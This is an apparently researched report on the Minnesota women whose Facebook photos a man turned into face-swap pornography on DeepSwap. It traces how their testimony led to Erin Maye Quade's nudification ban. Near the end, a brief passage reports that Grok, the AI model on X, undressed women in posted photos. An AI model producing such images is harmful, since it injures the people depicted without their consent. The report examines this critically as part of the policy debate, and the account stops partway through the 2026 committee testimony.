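# The Minnesota nudify-app victims and their testimony for Erin Maye Quade's bill

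## The discovery in 2024 and the gap in the law

In June 2024 a group of women in Minnesota learned that a man they had known for years had used an AI website to turn their Facebook photos into fake pornography. He had done this to more than 80 women. He admitted it, but the women could not find a law that he had broken, which made the case useful to lawmakers. Three of the women, Molly Kelley, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, went to the police, then to state senator Erin Maye Quade, and later to committees of the Minnesota legislature, where they testified for a ban on nudify services. These are websites and apps that use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into realistic nude or sexual images. Minnesota enacted a ban in May 2026, and a federal court has since put it on hold.

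### How the women found out

The fullest account comes from CNBC (2025), whose reporters met the three women in Minneapolis in July 2025. According to CNBC, the man's estranged wife, who has since divorced him, found the images on his computer, photographed the screen with her phone, and started to tell the women in them.

Guistolise, a technology consultant, was at dinner with colleagues on a work trip in Oregon when the wife, an acquaintance, texted her. The two talked for nearly two hours that night. Kelley, a law student, also found out by text and asked the wife to come over that afternoon. Kelley, who was six months pregnant at the time, told CNBC that hours went by before she could bring herself to look at the pictures.

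Both women had considered the man a close friend. In *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026), a press release from RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, Kelley said she had been friends with him for more than 20 years. Guistolise later testified that she had trusted him for just as long.

Kelley then did much of the work an investigator might have been expected to do. She recognized good friends in the phone pictures, many of them from the Minneapolis service industry, and told them. She bought facial-recognition software to identify the women she didn't recognize. Hurley, a massage therapist, was on a cruise off the western coast of Canada when she received an urgent text from Kelley. She later helped identify and notify the others, according to her testimony in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion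 for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief defending the later ban. When CNBC published its report in September 2025, more than a year after the discovery, about half a dozen women remained unidentified, and some of them presumably still don't know about the pictures.

Reports differ on the number of women. *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (MPR News, 2026) gives 80, *Minnesota Senate bill targets websites where users create 'deepfake' porn videos* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) gives about 85, and CNBC gives more than 80. Kelley spoke of "about 80, 85 other women" in the Associated Press' *Minnesota Considers Blocking 'Nudify' Apps That Use AI To Make Explicit Images*. These figures don't seem to seriously contradict each other, since the women were counting from phone pictures of a screen, some faces were unnamed, and some speakers leave themselves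 out of the total.

The disagreement over where the women lived is slightly more substantial. CNBC reported that all of them lived in the Minneapolis area, but Kelley told reporters only that most lived in Minnesota. Kelley's version is safer. She identified the women, except for half a dozen whom nobody had managed to identify, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure where those women lived.

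### What the man had used

Nudify services require no coding or image-editing skills. A user uploads a photo, an AI model generates a new image or video from it, and the user can download the result. Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told CNBC that the process requires only one photo and takes less time than making a cup of coffee.

The term "nudify" covers two different techniques. An undressing tool keeps the face, pose and room from the original photo and replaces the clothes with an invented body. A face swap puts the target's face on someone else's body in an existing image or video, so the nudity is real but belongs to another woman. USENIX, an association for computing researchers, has published a description of nudification sites that show both kinds of output, with clothed women made to look nude and celebrities inserted into explicit scenes.

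The difference matters because a face-swap tool need not look like a pornography tool. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. The apps are marketed as a playful way to make friends laugh. The researchers found that 109 would produce nonconsensual intimate images, and that 16 more blocked some attempts and allowed others.

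The Minnesota man had used face swaps. CNBC saw some of his wife's pictures of his page on DeepSwap, a site whose operators did not answer CNBC's questions. The page showed the women's faces in neat rows of eight, which reminded the reporter of a school yearbook. Clicking a face opened a collection of generated images of that woman in various sexual acts, with her face merged onto other women's nude bodies. Kelley described seeing her own face "very realistically on someone else's body, in images and videos."

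The source photos were ordinary. One of Guistolise's came from a family vacation and another from her goddaughter's college graduation. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, the pictures of all three women came from private Facebook pages. The privacy settings didn't keep this man out because he was a friend.

### Why the existing laws did not reach him

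Guistolise and Kelley each filed a police report, and Guistolise obtained a restraining order against the man. Neither step did anything about the images.

Minnesota already had a law against sexual deepfakes. Maye Quade, a Democrat from Apple Valley, had sponsored it in the state Senate, and it took effect on August 1, 2023. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes lists the crime as *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*. A person commits it by intentionally disseminating a realistic sexual deepfake of someone identifiable, while knowing or having reason to know that the person depicted did not consent to the dissemination. The basic offense is a gross misdemeanor. Aggravating facts, such as posting the image on a website or intending to harass, raise the maximum to three years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

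Most of this fits the Minneapolis case well. The women were identifiable, since their friends had identified them, and they had not consented. The drafters had also foreseen the technique, since the statute separately lists another person's intimate parts presented as the victim's, as in a face swap, and artificially generated intimate parts, which an undressing tool produces.

The statute covers only dissemination, which it defines as distributing the deepfake to at least one person other than the one it depicts, or publishing it in a medium open to the public. A man who makes such images and keeps them on his own computer has done neither. The omission seems deliberate, because the same statute provides that a victim's consent to the "creation or possession" of a deepfake is no defense to disseminating it. The legislators thus recognized creation and possession as separate acts but made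 neither an offense.

A lawsuit against the man faced the same obstacle. The 2023 act also lets victims sue, but only over intentional dissemination. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law criminalizes creating sex-related deep fake activity* explains this limit, although its headline wrongly says the law criminalizes creation.

Lawmakers probably borrowed this design from the state's "revenge porn" laws, which deal with spreading private sexual images without consent. Minnesota House staff noted in their summary of the act that its provisions closely resemble those laws. In a typical revenge porn case, the picture is real and the person in it may have been happy for a partner to have it, so the wrong begins when the partner shows it to others. With a deepfake, making the image is already a wrong. Kelley makes this argument in The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban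 on 'nudification' apps*, where she places the harm "at creation".

The older revenge-porn law did not help either. According to The 19th, Kelley's reasons were that nothing indicated the man had ill intent and that the pictures were not consensual images to begin with. The dissemination requirement would have been an obstacle under that law too. Possessing the images could have been a crime if any of the women had been a minor, but all of them were adults.

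Maye Quade reads the 2023 law more broadly. She told the Star Tribune that the websites already violate it when they send the finished image back to the user, and that nobody has prosecuted them for it. The text gives her some support, since the user is a person other than the woman depicted. But a prosecutor would have to show that an automated site disseminated the image intentionally and had reason to know that the woman objected. The statute also protects interactive computer services from liability that arises solely from content another person provided, and it is unclear whether that covers a picture generated by the site's own model. Even if Maye Quade is right, her reading would apply the law to DeepSwap without changing the man's legal position.

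### Looking for proof of sharing

Police told the women that they would have to prove someone had intentionally shared the images, according to FOX 9's *'Nudified' photos victimized Minnesota women who now hope for change*. So the women looked for copies. Kelley searched pornography sites. Hurley wrote to an ex-boyfriend and other male friends, asking them to take a screenshot if they ever came across the fake pornography of her, "because we'd be able to prove dissemination at that point." They found nothing. "The burden is on us to show dissemination of these images," Kelley later told MPR News, adding that sometimes the evidence is not there.

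Some accounts say the images were shared online. FOX 9 opened its report with women whose naked bodies "are shared over the Internet", and RAINN wrote of pictures "distributed across the internet". These statements are hard to reconcile with the women's search. They had every reason to find a shared copy, because it would have given them a case, and CNBC and The 19th both report that, as far as anyone knew, the images existed only on the man's computer.

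The women could not rule out that a copy existed elsewhere. DeepSwap states in its privacy policy that it holds a user's content on servers in Ireland for seven days and then deletes it, but the women had only the company's word for that. When Hurley speaks of images being on the internet forever, she is probably describing a fear that nobody can dispel. The fear is reasonable, but prosecutors could not use it as evidence of dissemination.

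Law enforcement made no more progress than the women had. Kelley called the agencies' response "inconsistent" and "disheartening", and told the Star Tribune that police had instructed her to ask the man politely to stop. Hurley gave the images of herself to her local police and the FBI. She also filled out the FBI's online crime report, a copy of which she showed to CNBC, but never heard back.

The man admitted to CNBC by email that he had made the deepfakes and said that he felt guilty and ashamed, though CNBC quotes no direct apology to the women. His former wife called what he did "horrific, inexcusable, and unforgivable" and asked for stronger laws against both the people who misuse the technology and the companies that make it available. Kelley, a law student who had spent a year on the question, said, "He did not break any laws that we're aware of," and called that "problematic". No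 court has ruled on the question. CNBC was similarly cautious, writing that his actions "may have been legal".

### The federal law that came a year later

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Senators Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Ted Cruz of Texas. The act makes publishing sexual images of a person online without consent, including AI-generated images, a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Social media platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice.

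Kelley had testified for the federal bill in 2024, according to RAINN, but it would not have covered her own case even if Congress had passed it years earlier. The act makes it a crime to publish the images, and there was no sign that the man had published any. Its removal requirement helps only if a victim has found her picture on a platform. The act also gives victims no right to sue for damages, as The 19th points out. Hurley complained to a House committee in 2026 that people can still make the images under the act.

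FindLaw, a legal information site, says flatly that nudify apps are not legal, and points out that federal law and many state laws forbid posting or distributing the images. Minnesota already had such a law in June 2024, but it did nothing for these women.

### The call with Maye Quade

Kelley could not press charges or sue anyone, so she began calling everyone she could think of. The group looked for a sympathetic lawmaker and found Maye Quade, who was both an obvious and an awkward choice because the law that had failed them was hers. Maye Quade later told the Star Tribune that she was "horrified" to learn that the law had not completely dealt with the problem. She said deepfake technology had been moving so fast that lawmakers had wanted to pass something.

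Kelley arranged a video call with Senator Maye Quade in early August 2024, about two months after the first texts. Several of the women joined and told the senator what the man had done and how little the law allowed them to do about it.

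## The 2025 bill and the first testimony

Maye Quade spent the next six months working on a new bill. The women met with her again in late October 2024. Kelley, who had given birth that September, told CNBC that one of the meetings was a "blur". RAINN credits Kelley with helping to create the bill and campaigning for it.

Maye Quade introduced SF 1119 on February 6, 2025. According to the Minnesota Legislature's status page, *SF 1119*, Republican Zach Duckworth joined as a co-author four days later. The same day, the Senate moved the bill from its commerce committee to the Judiciary and Public Safety Committee.

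### What the bill would have banned

Senate counsel Priyanka Premo (2025) summarized the bill in *S.F. No. 1119* on February 18, the day before its first hearing. The bill would prohibit anyone who controls a website, application, software or program from letting users access, use or download it to nudify an image or video. To "nudify" meant to alter an image or video so that it reveals an intimate part that the original did not show.

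The full text of the bill as introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), defines nudification more loosely than the summary suggests. It adds a second test, whether a reasonable person would believe that the depiction reveals an intimate part of an identifiable individual, and joins it to the first with "or". So an alteration could count as nudification even if it was crude and showed nobody in particular. The text also has no exception for consent, and an operator could break the rule without knowing what a customer was doing.

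This design closely follows the Minneapolis case. The 2023 law had not helped the women because it required proof of sharing. Under SF 1119, DeepSwap's operator would have broken the rule whenever the man used the site to make a picture, even if he never showed it to anyone.

But the bill would not have punished the man himself. Maye Quade could have added creation and possession to the 2023 crime, which looks simpler, but she targeted the companies to prevent the harm. "Once somebody has already done it, the harm has been caused," she told the Star Tribune. A ban on creation by users would also have depended on somebody finding the pictures, which in this case happened only because the man's wife looked at his computer.

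The women also could not have used the new law for what had already happened to them. It was to take effect on August 1, 2025, more than a year after they learned of the images, and cover only claims arising on or after that date.

### Damages and the penalty

Under the bill, an injured person could sue the operator for up to three times her actual damages, including mental anguish. She could also ask for punitive damages, attorney fees and an order requiring the operator to stop. The bill set no minimum award, so she would have had to prove how much harm the images had caused her.

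The $500,000 figure is the civil penalty that the attorney general could seek on the state's behalf. The February text set it at "not less than $500,000" for each unlawful access, download or use. Ten uses by one customer would have cost an operator at least $5 million, and a judge could not have set a lower penalty for a small or careless developer. On March 28 the Judiciary committee changed the minimum to a maximum. Premo's second summary, written on April 3 under the same title, gives the penalty as "up to $500,000". The 2026 law has the same maximum, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives.

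News reports often mixed these up. FOX 9's *'Nudification' fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion* said that victims could sue for damages of at least $500,000 and that the attorney general would enforce any criminal penalty. The bill did not guarantee victims that sum, and it created no crime. In early March, AP reported a penalty of "up to" $500,000, when the published text still made that the minimum. In September, CNBC wrote of a $500,000 fine for every explicit deepfake. By then $500,000 was the maximum, and the penalty applied to each use of the service rather than each picture.

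Under the March text, the state would distribute the penalties each year as grants to organizations that help victims of sexual assault, domestic violence, child abuse and other crimes. A woman who sued would not receive any of that money directly.

### The hearing of February 19

The Minnesota Senate's *Agenda for Wednesday, February 19, 2025* lists the bill but no witnesses, so the speakers' names have to come from press reports. Reporters quoted Maye Quade, Sandi Johnson of RAINN, and Megan Hurley, but others may also have spoken.

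Maye Quade focused on how easily the apps could be used, mostly by or against children. She told the committee that anyone could put a photo of the senators' children or grandchildren into an app and get a realistic pornographic video, and that children could do the same to classmates and teachers. She said the companies would only have to switch off one function, and users could still give people purple hair. The focus on children was probably a good way to hold the committee's attention, but every known victim in the case behind the bill was an adult.

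Hurley reportedly made the same point from experience, telling the senators that it was "too easy for one person to use their phone or computer" to make convincing nudes of them, their friends and their families. The number of women involved supports her claim, since one man had made all the images with a consumer website.

Johnson argued that companies should be held accountable "for their product design". When methamphetamine spread through Minnesota, she said, lawmakers went after the chemicals people used to make it, and they should now go after the sites that make the images. According to AP, she also testified that images, once created, can spread quickly and become nearly impossible to remove.

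That last argument is weaker than the one the women needed. It treats creation as dangerous because sharing may follow, so a tougher law against sharing could answer it. Kelley held that making the image is already an injury. Maye Quade agreed, telling AP that the harm lay in the images existing at all. RAINN's *Support SF 1119*, a handout for the hearing, used both arguments. It described the trauma of having one's image used this way as lifelong and pointed out that state law did not prohibit creating such images.

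To show the scale of the problem, the handout also cited a finding by Graphika, a social network analysis firm, that more than 24 million people had used nudify apps in one month of 2023. It cited a separate study of nudify apps in which half could place the person in a photo into sexual scenes. Users of the apps studied could generate undressed images without confirming that they were adults.

The women complained that the police had done little, but neither FOX 9 nor the Star Tribune reported that anyone told the committee this at the hearing. Kelley made her complaint to reporters.

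The committee laid the bill over without voting on whether to advance it. A weekly update on public-safety legislation by MCPA (2025) records "a lengthy discussion" beforehand, and FOX 9 reported that the senators wanted time for further amendments.

### What the women told reporters

Five days later, on Monday, February 24, Maye Quade held a news conference at the Capitol with Hurley and Kelley. Much of what the public read about the case that winter came from this event and from interviews, and readers could easily mistake it for testimony. AP wrote that Minnesota was considering the bill "backed by her testimony", referring to Kelley, but it only describes her speaking with reporters. No account of the February 19 hearing quotes Kelley.

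Hurley seems to have made much the same statement twice. The Star Tribune quotes her sentence about one person with a phone or computer as committee testimony, and AP prints a slightly different version without saying where she said it. "I have been humiliated," she said at the Capitol that Monday, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Senate bill aims to ban AI programs*. She added that she had never taken a nude picture or exchanged one with anybody. She told AP that the images felt especially humiliating because she is a massage therapist, a job that some people already sexualize.

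Kelley told FOX 9 that the means to do this were on everyone's phone, and that it did not happen in "faraway, dark, creepy corners of the internet". She had worried that her employer, colleagues, clients and neighbors might have seen the pictures.

The Star Tribune's interviews provided the strongest evidence that the images caused harm without being shared. Kelley had stopped going to work in person. In meetings she was "deeply paranoid" that the people around her had seen the videos and were wondering whether it was her. Hurley missed two months of work and no longer felt comfortable being alone at her workplace. As far as anyone knew, the images had never left the man's computer, so these losses came from knowing that the images existed and not being able to find out who had seen them. A court can also put a dollar figure on lost work, which matters under a bill that multiplies actual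 damages.

Maye Quade told the Star Tribune that other companies could comply with the bill because Facebook's AI tool already refused to make explicit images. That is a fair point about large, general-purpose services, but a site that sells nudification would have nothing left to offer Minnesotans if it turned the function off. It would also have to work out which visitors are in Minnesota.

### The legal objections

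Most states had by then banned sharing sexual deepfakes, according to AP, and law enforcement had focused on distribution and possession. San Francisco had sued several nudify websites in August 2024, but under existing state laws. A statute against the tools themselves was new, and the lawyers reporters consulted doubted it would hold up in court.

Wayne Unger of the Quinnipiac University School of Law and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told AP they thought the bill was too broad to survive a court challenge, mainly because of the First Amendment. Pfefferkorn suggested that a ban limited to images of real children might fare better, since the Constitution generally does not protect those. Jane Kirtley, who teaches media law at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that the Supreme Court had never let the government ban a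 technology because someone could use it for harm. Kirtley said nude depictions can be parody, art or political commentary, and the bill made no exception for these.

Maye Quade replied that the bill was legally sound because it regulated conduct, not speech. Her argument has some merit, since running a commercial service is conduct and the bill did not punish anyone for publishing a picture. But whether the operator broke the law would depend on what the picture showed. In her own example, a tool could legally give a woman purple hair but not make her naked. A judge could easily call that a rule about content, and American courts are most skeptical of speech laws based on content.

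She later offered CNBC a comparison with the old laws against peeping into a window and taking explicit photos of the person inside. The comparison explains the injury well, because a peeping victim is wronged even if nobody else sees the photos, but it is less effective as a defense of SF 1119. Peeping laws punish the person at the window, while the bill would have punished the equivalent of the camera maker. RAINN's comparisons have a related weakness. In a letter to the Judiciary committee, Montague (2025), the group's director of state legislative affairs, likened nudification technology to cocaine and child sex dolls, which legislators ban outright. Unlike nudification technology, cocaine does not produce pictures, so banning it raises no free speech question.

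Unger also objected that the bill was vague. He said Minnesota would need to "add a lot more clarity" and narrow what it meant by nudification. The distinction between conduct and speech doesn't answer this objection, because a rule about conduct can also be vague. Unger was right about the February text, because it joined two tests with "or".

Pfefferkorn's remaining concern was that even a bill limited to children might conflict with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users generate. Maye Quade's reply is more persuasive here. With an undressing tool, the company's model creates the nude body, so the company would be liable for something it did itself. A face-swap site might have a better defense if the customer uploads both the face and the pornographic video, since more of the result then comes from the customer.

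These arguments later reached court when Elon Musk's AI company sued over the enacted law on First Amendment grounds. An appeals court put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

Maye Quade herself acknowledged another weakness, telling CNBC in 2025 that Minnesota would struggle to enforce the law against foreign companies. This is a serious problem in this case because the operator of DeepSwap appeared to be abroad. A Minnesota court could order such a company to pay but have no practical way to collect. She thought a federal law would work better, since a national government can do far more about a company in another country. In March she had told AP that if Congress would not act, she hoped to get as many states as possible to do so, and that she would share her proposal with legislators elsewhere.

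### The rewrite and the second delay

The Judiciary committee took the bill up again on March 28, in a long meeting with dozens of other bills. The Minnesota Senate's *Minutes* (2025) list one witness on SF 1119, Shannon Shevlin, and none of the three women. The committee's rules for the day barred testimony it had already received at another hearing, which would have kept Hurley from repeating hers, so the women's absence does not necessarily mean they had lost interest.

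The Minnesota Senate's committee report shows that the senators replaced the whole text, and several changes dealt with the complaint about vagueness. They changed the "or" to "and", so a picture now had to meet both tests. It had to show an intimate part not shown in an original picture of an identifiable individual, and it had to be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part was that individual's. They also gave the right to sue to the person depicted instead of anyone "injured". The senators made these changes about three weeks after AP published Unger's criticism, but the committee's papers don't link the two.

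The new wording also fits a face swap better. The February text covered altering an image to reveal what the original did not show, which describes an undressing tool. In a face swap, the altered image may be pornography that was already explicit, in which case the women would have had to rely on the second test alone. The March text covers images that a service has "altered or generated", and the comparison is with an original picture of the victim, such as a Facebook photo of her clothed.

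The Minnesota Legislature's amended text broadened the bill in other respects. It added "other service" to the list of products and forbade operators to nudify an image on a user's behalf. It also gave Minnesota courts jurisdiction whenever either party lived in the state, and let a victim sue in her own county. The senators did not limit the bill to children, as Pfefferkorn had suggested, and they added no exception for consent, art or parody. They adopted the amendment by voice vote and sent the bill to the Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee.

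That committee met on April 3, with SF 1119 as its only business. The Minnesota Senate's *Agenda* (2025), which gives the date as April 4, lists Megan Hurley and Jessica Guistolise under the bill. The committee's minutes do not mention any witnesses, so the official record shows only that the two women were due to speak. They probably did, since the meeting spent 31 minutes on a single bill. The written minutes are so brief that they may leave witnesses out.

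The chair, Matt Klein, moved to lay the bill over, and the meeting ended at 1:07 p.m. According to the action history in FastDemocracy's *SF 1119*, the committee did not return to the bill until April 2026.

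## CNBC's investigation and other press coverage

Most of the early coverage followed Maye Quade's news conference on February 24, 2025. CBS News ran a few paragraphs centered on Hurley's statement, and FOX 9 quoted Hurley and Kelley. AP's story was circulating by March 4, according to OECD's *Minnesota Considers Ban on AI 'Nudify' Apps Creating Non-Consensual Explicit Images* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The Star Tribune published a story three days later. AP probably reached the most readers, since news outlets across the country reprint its work.

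All four reports were about the women and the bill. None named the website or quoted the man, and Guistolise does not appear in any of them. The reporters didn't describe seeing any of the pictures, so readers had little evidence of what had happened beyond the women's accounts.

### What the reporters saw and what they heard from others

In late September 2025, CNBC published Jonathan Vanian's long report on the women and the nudify industry. Vanian and his colleague Katie Tarasov had met the three women and Maye Quade in Minneapolis on July 11. CNBC interviewed more than two dozen people, including victims' relatives, lawyers, security researchers and people who work on trust and safety at tech companies. The man and his former wife answered by email. CNBC withheld both surnames, hers to protect her privacy and his because he said he had mental health struggles.

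The reporters viewed some of the photos the wife had taken of the man's screen with her phone, and the three women showed them explicit images with their own faces and other women's. Together with the man's admission, this leaves little doubt that he made the images with DeepSwap.

Other parts of the story depend on what people told the reporters. The wife told Guistolise that there were more than 80 women, and CNBC doesn't say it counted the faces. The FBI confirmed that it had received CNBC's questions but did not answer them, so only Hurley's account supports the claim that the bureau never replied to her.

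The claim that the man never shared the images is the least certain. CNBC wrote that the women knew of no distribution "as far as they were aware", and did not quote the man on the subject. CNBC then dropped this qualification in its own summary, which Newsio reposted as *5 takeaways from CNBC's investigation into 'nudify' apps and sites*, and wrote that the man "never distributed the content". The first version is more reliable because nobody had established that he never did.

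CNBC also added to the evidence that the images caused harm without being shared. In the summary that Newsio reposted, Guistolise said the click of a camera at a conference left her trembling and short of breath, a month after she learned of the images. Kelley told CNBC that her doctor had warned her during her pregnancy about the effect of stress on her insulin. She now avoids social media and never announced her second child's birth there. These are the women's own accounts, but they fit what Kelley and Hurley had told the Star Tribune six months earlier. Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told CNBC that an unposted image can still hang over a victim "like a sword of Damocles", a comparison Kelley had also made in the Star Tribune in March.

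The earlier reports covered the law better. AP and the Star Tribune both asked lawyers whether the bill would survive a First Amendment challenge, a question CNBC's written report omits. CNBC's report focuses on the risk from the Trump administration, which wanted states to let federal AI rules override their own. Kelley said she worried that women like her would be sacrificed to a geopolitical race for powerful AI.

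### DeepSwap

CNBC's main addition was to name the website, DeepSwap, and look into the company behind it. It found that DeepSwap charged $19.99 a month for a premium subscription, which included credits for AI video, faster processing and higher-quality images. Leigh Cassidy Gibson, a researcher at the University of Florida, confirmed that DeepSwap was one of 20 nudification websites she and her colleagues had studied, although their paper did not name it. CNBC also found a public Discord server associated with DeepSwap where users seemed to be asking each other to make sexual deepfakes from photos they posted. Discord declined to comment.

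DeepSwap's terms of service prohibit users from uploading a third party's private or personal information without that person's consent. CNBC could not tell whether the company had any way of enforcing this. The rule evidently didn't stop the man from uploading photos of dozens of women without their consent.

The company's promise to delete content after seven days is also hard to reconcile with the number of faces and images on the man's page. Perhaps he made everything within a week, the site kept some of it for longer, or the policy was different in June 2024, more than a year before CNBC described it. CNBC did not address the discrepancy. Deletion would give victims only limited protection anyway, because users can download the images first.

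It is unclear who runs DeepSwap. In July 2025 the company put out a press release from Hong Kong that quoted a chief executive, but CNBC could find no information about this person online. The press contact did not answer several emails. DeepSwap's terms referred to Hong Kong that month, but by September they named Mindspark AI Limited, gave an address in Dublin, and were under Irish law. CNBC does not explain the change. A company can easily rewrite its terms, so the new address doesn't show that anyone who runs the site is in Ireland.

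The Irish address could still matter, because an EU ban on nudification tools took effect on December 2, 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. A European regulator could reach an Irish company much more easily than a Minnesota court could, and Maye Quade had already conceded that the state's courts would have difficulty with foreign companies. But the ban has had little visible effect so far. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, and the one that seemed to be offline was governed by Estonian law. The article does not name the ten sites, so it is unclear whether DeepSwap is among them. The Irish office that coordinates enforcement was five months old at the time.

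### Advertisements and app stores

CNBC asked the companies that help customers find nudify services what they were doing about those services. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had strict rules against ads with nudity and sexual activity, shared information about nudify services with other companies, and was improving its technology against advertisers who tried to get around the rules. Apple said it regularly removed and rejected apps that broke its guidelines on offensive and pornographic content. Google declined to comment.

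Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind a nudify service called CrushAI in June 2025, and in September it told CNBC that it had removed thousands of ads and sent cease-and-desist letters. But the ads continued. Alexios Mantzarlis, an AI security expert at Cornell Tech, and a colleague counted 4,215 of them between June 11 and September 10. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports at least 9,156 more after that date, for 11 tools. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that the publication found more than 25,000 in all of 2025. Part of the increase could come from better searching, and some of the later ads seem to have led to scams that never delivered a nude image. Even so, the numbers show little sign of a crackdown.

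In January 2026 The Journal, an Irish news site, looked at 16 apps that could swap faces or change clothes in photos and videos. Their listings on the Apple and Google stores didn't indicate that they could make pornography, but their Facebook ads promoted that use. A reviewer who read only the store listing would have had no reason to reject them, which is another problem with Apple's reply.

### How large the market is

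CNBC's figures for the size of the industry come from *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 analysis by Mantzarlis and the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos. Lakatos reviewed 85 websites that sell nudification. CNBC reported that the sites together had 18.6 million unique visitors a month and took in about $36 million a year.

Both numbers are rough. If the visitor total adds up the visitors to each site, it counts a person who uses three sites three times. It also misses people who get their images through Discord or Telegram. Mantzarlis called the revenue figure conservative, and it covers only sites that specifically promote nudification. At DeepSwap's price, $36 million a year would pay for about 150,000 year-round subscriptions, less than 1% of the number of monthly visitors, so either most visitors pay little or nothing or the revenue estimate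 is much too low.

A second study, ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found 31 sites with a total of 20.7 million visits in May 2025. One person can make many visits in a month, so the two studies agree only that the audience is in the millions.

The sites also depend on well-known companies. Lakatos found signs that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85, and users could log in to 53 of them with a Google account.

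Traffic to nudify sites does not seem to have fallen since CNBC's report. Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten of the top sites in October 2025, the month after the report, up 4% from six months earlier. NewsIreland.EU reported a German think tank's count of more than 38 million visits to the ten leading sites in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, so these figures don't prove that the audience nearly quadrupled.

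### Face-swap apps outside the count

These estimates would not include a face-swap app that never mentions nudity, although such an app can do what DeepSwap did for the man. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, the study mentioned earlier, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tried to find out how common such apps are. They found that 109 of 155 apps produced nude images.

The researchers searched Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They excluded 265, mostly because the app had no face-swap feature, accepted only the developer's own pictures as the target body, or didn't work. In each remaining app, they tried to put four clothed people's faces onto nude bodies. All the test images were AI-generated and showed a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. An app counted as unsafe only if all four swaps succeeded. Of the 16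 apps that blocked only some of the swaps, half failed only on images of people with dark skin.

Among the iPhone apps, 80% allowed all four swaps, compared with 59% of the Android apps. The researchers suggest that policy may explain the gap, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple has no specific rule like this. None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification, so Apple would have to test face-swap apps to recognize most of these as nudifiers. Apple may well remove the nudifiers it recognizes, as it told CNBC. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the developers, Apple and Google were not taking the necessary precautions.

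Two of the findings resemble the Minnesota case. The store descriptions of 45 apps encouraged users to swap faces with friends, family or other people they knew, which is usually innocent but is also what the man did. Some apps warned users against uploading explicit material but still completed the swap when they did, so the warnings were no more effective than DeepSwap's consent rule.

The study covered only still images in phone apps, while the man used a website and also made videos. It measured what the apps can do, and nobody knows how many of their users make pornography. But it suggests that even if DeepSwap had been closed, a person with the same intentions could have bought the technique in an app store, where access cost $5.47 on average in the unsafe apps that charged for face swaps.

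### Whether the coverage moved legislators

CNBC's report cannot have prompted the bill, because the commerce committee had laid over the bill three months before CNBC's interviews in Minneapolis. By the time the report came out, the bill had already failed once. According to FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill*, legislators folded it into a large public safety and judiciary bill, but it did not make it through negotiations between the House and Senate. CNBC wrote that the bill was "still being considered", which was true in that Minnesota bills remain pending throughout a two-year session, but this made the bill's prospects sound better than they were.

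CNBC's report may have helped when legislators took up the issue again in 2026. It gave the case a national audience and kept the women in the news during months without a hearing. It also gave any legislator who doubted the story an independent account that included the man's own admission. But there is little evidence that it changed anyone's vote, and no legislator seems to have credited CNBC publicly. When Governor Tim Walz signed the ban, Ingstad Media's *Governor Walz Signs Nudification Technology Ban into Law* traced Maye Quade's work on it to her meeting with the women.

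The 2026 House version of the bill also banned advertisements for nudification, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. The 2025 Senate bill does not seem to have included such a ban. CNBC's coverage, which gave a lot of space to these ads, may have prompted the change, but legislators could easily have got the idea from Sandi Johnson of RAINN, who had already complained to the Star Tribune in March 2025 about ads that offered to "undress any girl you want".

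A much bigger story broke around the turn of the year, between CNBC's report and the 2026 votes, when people discovered that Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's social network X, would undress women in photos posted there. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. The public record gives no way to separate CNBC's influence on the law from the effect of that scandal.

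Journalism had a clearer effect on MrDeepFakes, once the largest deepfake pornography site. It shut down in May 2025, shortly after reporters from Canada, Denmark and the investigative outlet Bellingcat publicly identified its key operator. CNBC had no comparable success with DeepSwap because it could not find out who ran it.

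## The 2026 hearings, the law and the court challenge

Representative Jessica Hanson, a Democrat from Burnsville, sponsored the House version of the bill, HF 1606. The House commerce committee heard it on February 19, 2026, exactly a year after the first Senate hearing on SF 1119. Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley all testified, for about ten minutes in total. The Minnesota Attorney General's brief cites the start and end times of each person's testimony in the recording.

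### What the women told the committee

Kelley testified first. She described her doctors' worry during her pregnancy and said she stopped going to work because she didn't know where the images were, but much of her testimony was about children. She could choose not to post anything about her own sons, she said, but "any child on any playground can be turned into a target in seconds." A 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a pornographic deepfake before the next lesson. She was answering the usual advice about privacy settings, which had not protected the women.

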